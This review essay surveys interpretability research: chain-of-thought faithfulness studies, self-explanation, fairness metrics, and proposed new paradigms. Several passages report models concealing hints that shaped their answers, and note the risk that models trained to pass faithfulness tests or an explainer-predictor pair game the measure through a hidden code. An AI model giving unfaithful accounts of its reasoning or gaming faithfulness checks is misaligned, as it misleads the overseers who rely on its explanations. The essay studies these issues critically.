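Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this text can be part of how the model reaches the answer, because the model uses it as input when generating what follows. Researchers disagree about whether it is also a faithful explanation.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that unverified written reasoning isn't enough to explain a model. Much of their evidence comes from tests that plant a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the model mentions using it. In one of these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a different kind of study, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It partly used something like a lookup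 table for sums of roughly that size, but when asked, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

Barez and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought. By its classification, 21.7% built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning was faithful, including 14 of 35 papers on medical AI. The researchers still recommend using written reasoning for communication and for monitoring models.

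Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of that paper in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that the hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, since any short text has to leave out some of what happened inside the model. They don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful. To show that a hint can still affect the answer through reasoning that doesn't mention it, they took reasoning a model had written after seeing a hint and gave it to the model with the original, hint-free question. When the hint had been attributed to a Stanford professor, this reasoning made the hinted answer more likely in all the small models they tested, even though it never mentioned the professor.

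They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor was close to 90%. It stayed below 50% for the other two small models, and when the hint was hidden in metadata or formatting, extra attempts hardly raised the chance for any of the three. This evidence is weaker because the language model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint had a precision of only 36%, and such a judge will find more false mentions as it reads more attempts. Users also normally read only one attempt.

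The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Barez and colleagues count an explanation as faithful only if it discloses all the critical causes. The definition matters little to a rejected applicant, because reasoning that leaves out "Women's" conceals the bias either way.

How closely the text reflects the model's deliberation also depends on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations while it was still writing. On easier questions, the probes could often identify the answer long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and activations revealed the answer at almost the same rate.

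Even when a model's reasoning affects its answer, readers can't easily tell which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted models 50 times from each step of their solutions to maths problems to see how each step changed the chance of reaching the same answer. In one solution, two steps began with text suggesting a possible error. The first had no effect on that chance, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models given only the text were far from reliable at identifying the important steps.

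### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best case for self-explanations so far. They ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on a similar input. Madsen and colleagues had worried that people in such tests would rely on their general knowledge instead of the explanation. Mayne and colleagues deal with this by having other language models make each prediction twice, with and without the explanation, and measuring the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

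gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. They reached the same conclusion when they used the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users.

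They then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The difference is consistent but small. A model with no access to the first one's workings still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it seems to come from reasons that any capable model would give for that answer.

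Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong conclusion. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average gain isn't enough assurance for safety-critical uses. Their main results also cover only questions with two possible answers.

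## The argument for new interpretability paradigms

In the 2024 position paper *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, writing with Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard University, turned from testing particular explanations to asking why so many of them fail. They argue that neither the post-hoc nor the intrinsic approach has been fruitful, because both start from doubtful beliefs. They conclude that researchers should look for new approaches, but should not assume that these are faithful either.

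### Why fairness metrics can't replace explanations

Madsen and colleagues argue that developers still need explanations, however unreliable, because tests for accuracy and bias can miss cases like floor-buffing, which no one would have thought to include in a fairness metric. Data on even obvious attributes, such as race and disability, can be hard to collect because most of the world heavily regulates its use. Explanations can reveal a bias that existing metrics don't cover, and developers can then measure the harm with a new metric and add it to their routine checks.

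The floor-buffing case is weaker support than it looks. An investigation of hiring practices uncovered it, and the authors don't report that any explanation method helped. An importance measure might well have missed the problem, since it ranks only the words in a résumé, and the rejected résumés were the ones that didn't mention floor-buffing. A counterfactual explanation can add words, so it would have a better chance of revealing the problem.

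Fairness metrics also often disagree about the attributes they do cover, a problem Chandar has studied with Abdelrahman Zayed, also of Mila. *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (Zayed, Mordido et al., 2024) compares three metrics, BOLD, HolisticBias and HONEST, on ten language models. For each metric, the model continues prompts that mention different social groups. The researchers scored the continuations for toxicity and measured bias by adding up the distance of each group's score from the average. If the scores for three religions were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, for example, the average would be 0.2 and the bias would be 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2.

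Metrics that measure the same bias should give roughly the same models high scores. But the correlation between them, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was only 0.3 for gender and 0.18 for religion. Zayed and colleagues attribute this to differences in the prompts' grammar, wording, source and content, in how the metrics score bias, and in which groups they include. For gender, BOLD compares American actors with actresses, while HolisticBias also covers non-binary and transgender people.

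Their remedy, CAIRO, uses many versions of each prompt. ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Mistral each wrote five paraphrases. The researchers tried every combination of a given size and kept the ones on which the metrics agreed most. This raised the correlation between the metrics to 0.90 for gender and 0.98 for religion.

These figures are less impressive than they appear, because CAIRO selects prompts for the agreement it then reports. There are 6,435 ways to choose seven paraphrases out of 15, each metric can use a different choice, and the correlation is calculated across only ten models, so some choices would probably agree closely by chance. The average agreement across all combinations didn't improve in the same way as the researchers added paraphrases. A stronger test would try the chosen prompts on models that weren't used to select them. Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that metrics can agree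 and still measure the wrong thing.

Chandar and Zayed have also worked on reducing bias. Chandar Lab's *Publications* lists their papers on pruning, which removes parts of a network, and on modulating attention, which controls how much weight a model gives to each word. Researchers need fairness metrics to tell whether such methods work, and this is harder when the metrics disagree.

### The case against the two existing camps

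The intrinsic camp, whose best-known advocate is Cynthia Rudin, believes that only models designed to be explainable can be explained, and that such models can perform as well as black boxes. The post-hoc camp believes that black boxes are hard but possible to explain, and that they suit a wider range of uses.

Madsen and colleagues think the obstacle to using interpretable models has more to do with how companies work than with the trade-off between interpretability and performance that people often describe. Companies pick an off-the-shelf, general-purpose model and think about explanation later. Most researchers also look only at predictive performance, so the designers of interpretable models are always catching up. A company that can't build its own interpretable model has to choose between something basic, like a decision tree, and a pretrained black box that performs much better.

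They also object that intrinsic models are often only partly interpretable. In older text models, attention computes a weighted sum, and the weights seem to show how important each word is. But the weights apply to intermediate representations, and the network that produces these can mix information between words. In "not good", the representation at "good" may already contain the "not", so a high weight there doesn't show which word mattered. Neural module networks have a similar problem because each step in the chain is a black box, with little guarantee that the module called "filter" actually filters.

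The case against post-hoc methods is a history of promising ideas that later failed:

- **Importance measures.** Supposedly faithful measures disagree with each other, and their faithfulness varies with the model and the task. Some theoretical work suggests that faithful post-hoc measures may be impossible.
- **Neuron visualisation.** Researchers generated images that strongly activate a single neuron, and the results seemed to show neurons for noses or dogs. Later experiments, including some with human participants, found that the images didn't usefully explain what a neuron does.
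- **Probing.** Researchers train a small classifier to read a property, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations. Success seems to show that the model has learned grammar, but probes did equally well on untrained models.

Past failures are weak evidence against a whole approach, and Madsen and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a good post-hoc method will never appear. Their better argument is that, without guarantees, researchers couldn't recognise one if it did. But that is mainly a reason to improve measurement. The group's own results also suggest that the methods were only part of the problem. Leave-one-out, an ordinary post-hoc method, scored well on all 16 datasets after masked fine-tuning prepared the model for it.

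The claim that intrinsic models can't compete needs updating. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent designs and concludes that large models can have an interpretable structure and still perform competitively. Steerling-8B, a text generator from Guide Labs, is a good test. It learns from masked text and passes each prediction through a layer of concepts. Guide Labs built the library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label the training data. The score of each possible output word is the sum of contributions from individual concepts, plus a remainder.

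Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs found that the concept layer lowered performance by a small amount that didn't grow with scale. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B (48.2%) but behind Llama 3 8B (60.0%). After tuning, on a different set of six, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% and Llama 3 8B 55.4%. The company says the rival models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the shortfall may have little to do with interpretability. But the two Llama models date from 2023 and 2024, and the gap with today's models would be much wider.

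The complaint about partial interpretability still applies to Steerling-8B. An ordinary transformer produces its concepts, and of the 160 concepts that contribute to a score, the model learned up to 128 without human labels. The company says it guarantees answers to certain questions about the model, not an understanding of every part.

### Three proposed alternatives

Madsen and colleagues agree with the intrinsic camp that a model needs preparation before anyone can expect to explain it, and with the post-hoc camp that general-purpose models are worth keeping. Each of their three alternatives prepares a model through training, without restricting its architecture, and rests on the assumption that the training won't make the model's predictions worse.

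One paradigm, called learn-to-faithfully-explain, is to train a model until a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. Its central assumption is that an approximate measure of faithfulness is good enough to train on. Early versions trained two networks together: an explainer that selects a few words and a predictor that sees only those words. This setup can produce badly misleading explanations. Suppose that training rewards both networks whenever the predictor classifies a film review correctly. The explainer, which reads the whole review, can classify it and then select "the" for every positive review and "a" for every negative one. The predictor learns this code, so accuracy stays high. The selected word is what the predictor relied on, but the explainer, which is another black box, made the real decision.

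Neil Jethani and colleagues identified this problem in 2021 and proposed training the two networks separately, so that the predictor can't learn such a code. The explainer may still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Usha Bhalla, Suraj Srinivas and Lakkaraju replaced the explainer with an algorithm that removes unnecessary features, and trained the predictor to work with those that remain. In every version, the quality of the result depends on how well the measure used in training captures faithfulness.

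Of the alternatives, the group has developed the faithfulness measurable model furthest, using masked fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues describe it as replacing "inherently explainable" with "inherently measurable". The explanation can come from anywhere, even a random starting point, because researchers can use the model to score each candidate and search for the best. The central belief is that this search is computationally feasible, which is doubtful for long texts because beam search is slow. The method also works only for the type of explanation the model was trained to support, so a model trained with masks cannot be used to check an explanation written in sentences.

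The last alternative, which Elton proposed in 2020, is a model that explains itself. Its advocates believe that a model can learn to describe its own reasoning accurately. Because the same weights produce the answer and the explanation, the explanation could in principle draw on everything behind the answer. But models learn to explain from examples that people wrote or approved, which rewards explanations that sound right. Madsen and colleagues call this approach potentially dangerous and wrote in 2024 that there was no known way to make self-explanations faithful.

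There are now some partial answers. Doi and colleagues improved the scores by training on constructed explanations, and *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) turns existing faithfulness tests into a reward for reinforcement learning. As with the explainer and the predictor, the risk is that a model learns to pass the test without describing its reasoning any better. The tests are also in dispute. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises the assumption that a model should treat similar inputs alike, since a change in spacing or punctuation can alter a language model's answer. A self-explanation could then fail a test for reasons unrelated to its faithfulness.

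### Whether these are new paradigms

Madsen and colleagues offer the three paradigms as evidence that alternatives are possible, without claiming that any of them is the best. They say that a fourth, still unknown, may matter more.

It isn't clear that the three paradigms fall outside the old division between intrinsic and post-hoc methods. The group's 2021 survey already listed explanations in sentences as post-hoc, and a chatbot that justifies an answer after giving it fits that description. Gao and colleagues still divide the field in two. They call a method intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. A RoBERTa model with masked fine-tuning isn't intrinsic by this test, because a separate algorithm produces its word rankings. Yet Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs cite masked fine-tuning as an example of "inherent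 interpretability", which they define relative to a particular kind of explanation. They add that their overall recipe isn't new.

So Madsen's later work places the idea closer to the intrinsic side than the position paper did. The idea is still distinctive in that it prepares a model for explanation through its training data and leaves its architecture alone. It is better described as a third option between the two camps than as a break with both.

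None of the three proposals is yet a paradigm in the sense that Chandar and his co-authors borrow from the historian Thomas Kuhn, who meant achievements that a whole scientific community recognises and uses as a model for its work. They say that only hindsight can show whether one will become a paradigm. The existing camps also fit the definition poorly, since Chandar and his co-authors admit that there is no clear agreement on how to define them. In Kuhn's account, a field without a consensus on its basic theories and facts doesn't have a paradigm yet.

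The paper opens with historical cases, such as the dispute between Newton and Huygens over whether light is a particle or a wave. These cases show that two opposed views can both turn out to be partly right, but they can't show that the same is true of interpretability. The paper's argument hardly depends on the comparison, though, because it works equally well if "paradigm" just means "approach".

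### Mechanistic interpretability

A more serious gap is the paper's brief treatment of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what particular parts of a network do. One short paragraph describes it as an emerging field that helps researchers understand models but may not be directly relevant to practical tasks. The paper's criticism of neuron visualisation covers some early mechanistic work, but the paper doesn't assess mechanistic interpretability as a rival approach.

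It was already a large part of the field. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 19% were about mechanistic interpretability, 31% about concept-based explanations, and 18% about importance measures and similar methods, with some overlap between the first two. Social distance may partly explain the omission. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argue that "mechanistic" has several meanings because of a divide between interpretability communities, one of which grew out of language-processing research like the group's own.

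Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of neural networks as models of the mind. The field took from them the idea that networks represent things across many neurons at once. Its methods also come from them. Researchers switch off part of a network to see what changes, much as neuroscientists do by cooling a region of the brain.

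Sharkey describes two waves within this paradigm. The first, from about 2012, studied individual neurons and ran into trouble because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The second began around 2022 and relies on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. Sharkey thinks this second wave entered a crisis in 2025. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, features split into smaller ones when researchers use a larger set, and results on practical tasks are mixed. Sharkey tentatively proposes breaking down the weights instead of the activations. Sharkey also concedes that whether the field has a paradigm is subjective, and that mechanistic interpretability might count as pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning.

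This history fits the pattern of early promise and later disappointment that the position paper describes, so including it might have strengthened the case against post-hoc methods. Gao and colleagues classify sparse autoencoders as post-hoc, and Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs cite evidence that training a sparse autoencoder twice from different random starting points produces different features.

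But mechanistic interpretability also lets researchers change a component inside the model they want to explain and see whether the output changes as predicted. Gao and colleagues accept that this gives stronger evidence of faithfulness than other post-hoc methods do, at least for small parts of a model, though it is hard to combine many such findings into an account of the whole model.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from the stricter explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation also follows the steps the model takes. The group's definition of faithfulness is closer to the explanatory kind, but the erasure metric and the self-consistency check are closer to the behavioural kind.

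### Faithfulness and usefulness

In their position paper, Madsen and colleagues say little about whether people can understand or use an explanation, which they treat as a separate question. Several papers from 2026 focus on that question. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) proposes judging interpretability research by the specific decisions and interventions it makes possible.

Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Lakkaraju and Rudin, make the fullest case. They consider faithfulness usually necessary but rarely enough. A heat map on a mammogram may correctly highlight a lesion the radiologist has already seen, but not help with the diagnosis. A counterfactual explanation may correctly show that being younger would have changed the result for a rejected applicant, who can't change their age. Of the papers they sampled, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a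 study with users.

They also disagree about what researchers should do next. They want more work on definitions and evaluation first, since 77% of the papers propose new methods. They consider a view close to the 2024 position, that many existing methods are so flawed that it makes more sense to drop them and explore new directions. They reply that the field has no clear signal of progress, so more methods would probably add to the confusion. The two positions overlap, though, because Madsen and colleagues also ask for a specific, measurable definition of faithfulness that works for every method of a given type.

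Survey answers suggest that faithfulness still needs attention. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

Whether usefulness should come first depends on how researchers measure it. If they ask recruiters whether an explanation helped, a plausible story about the applicant's degree will score well. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend measuring whether explanations improve people's performance on a real task. For hiring software, researchers could plant a bias against the women's chess club and see whether auditors find it more often with the explanation than without. The story about the degree would fail that test, and so would a faithful explanation that the auditors couldn't understand.
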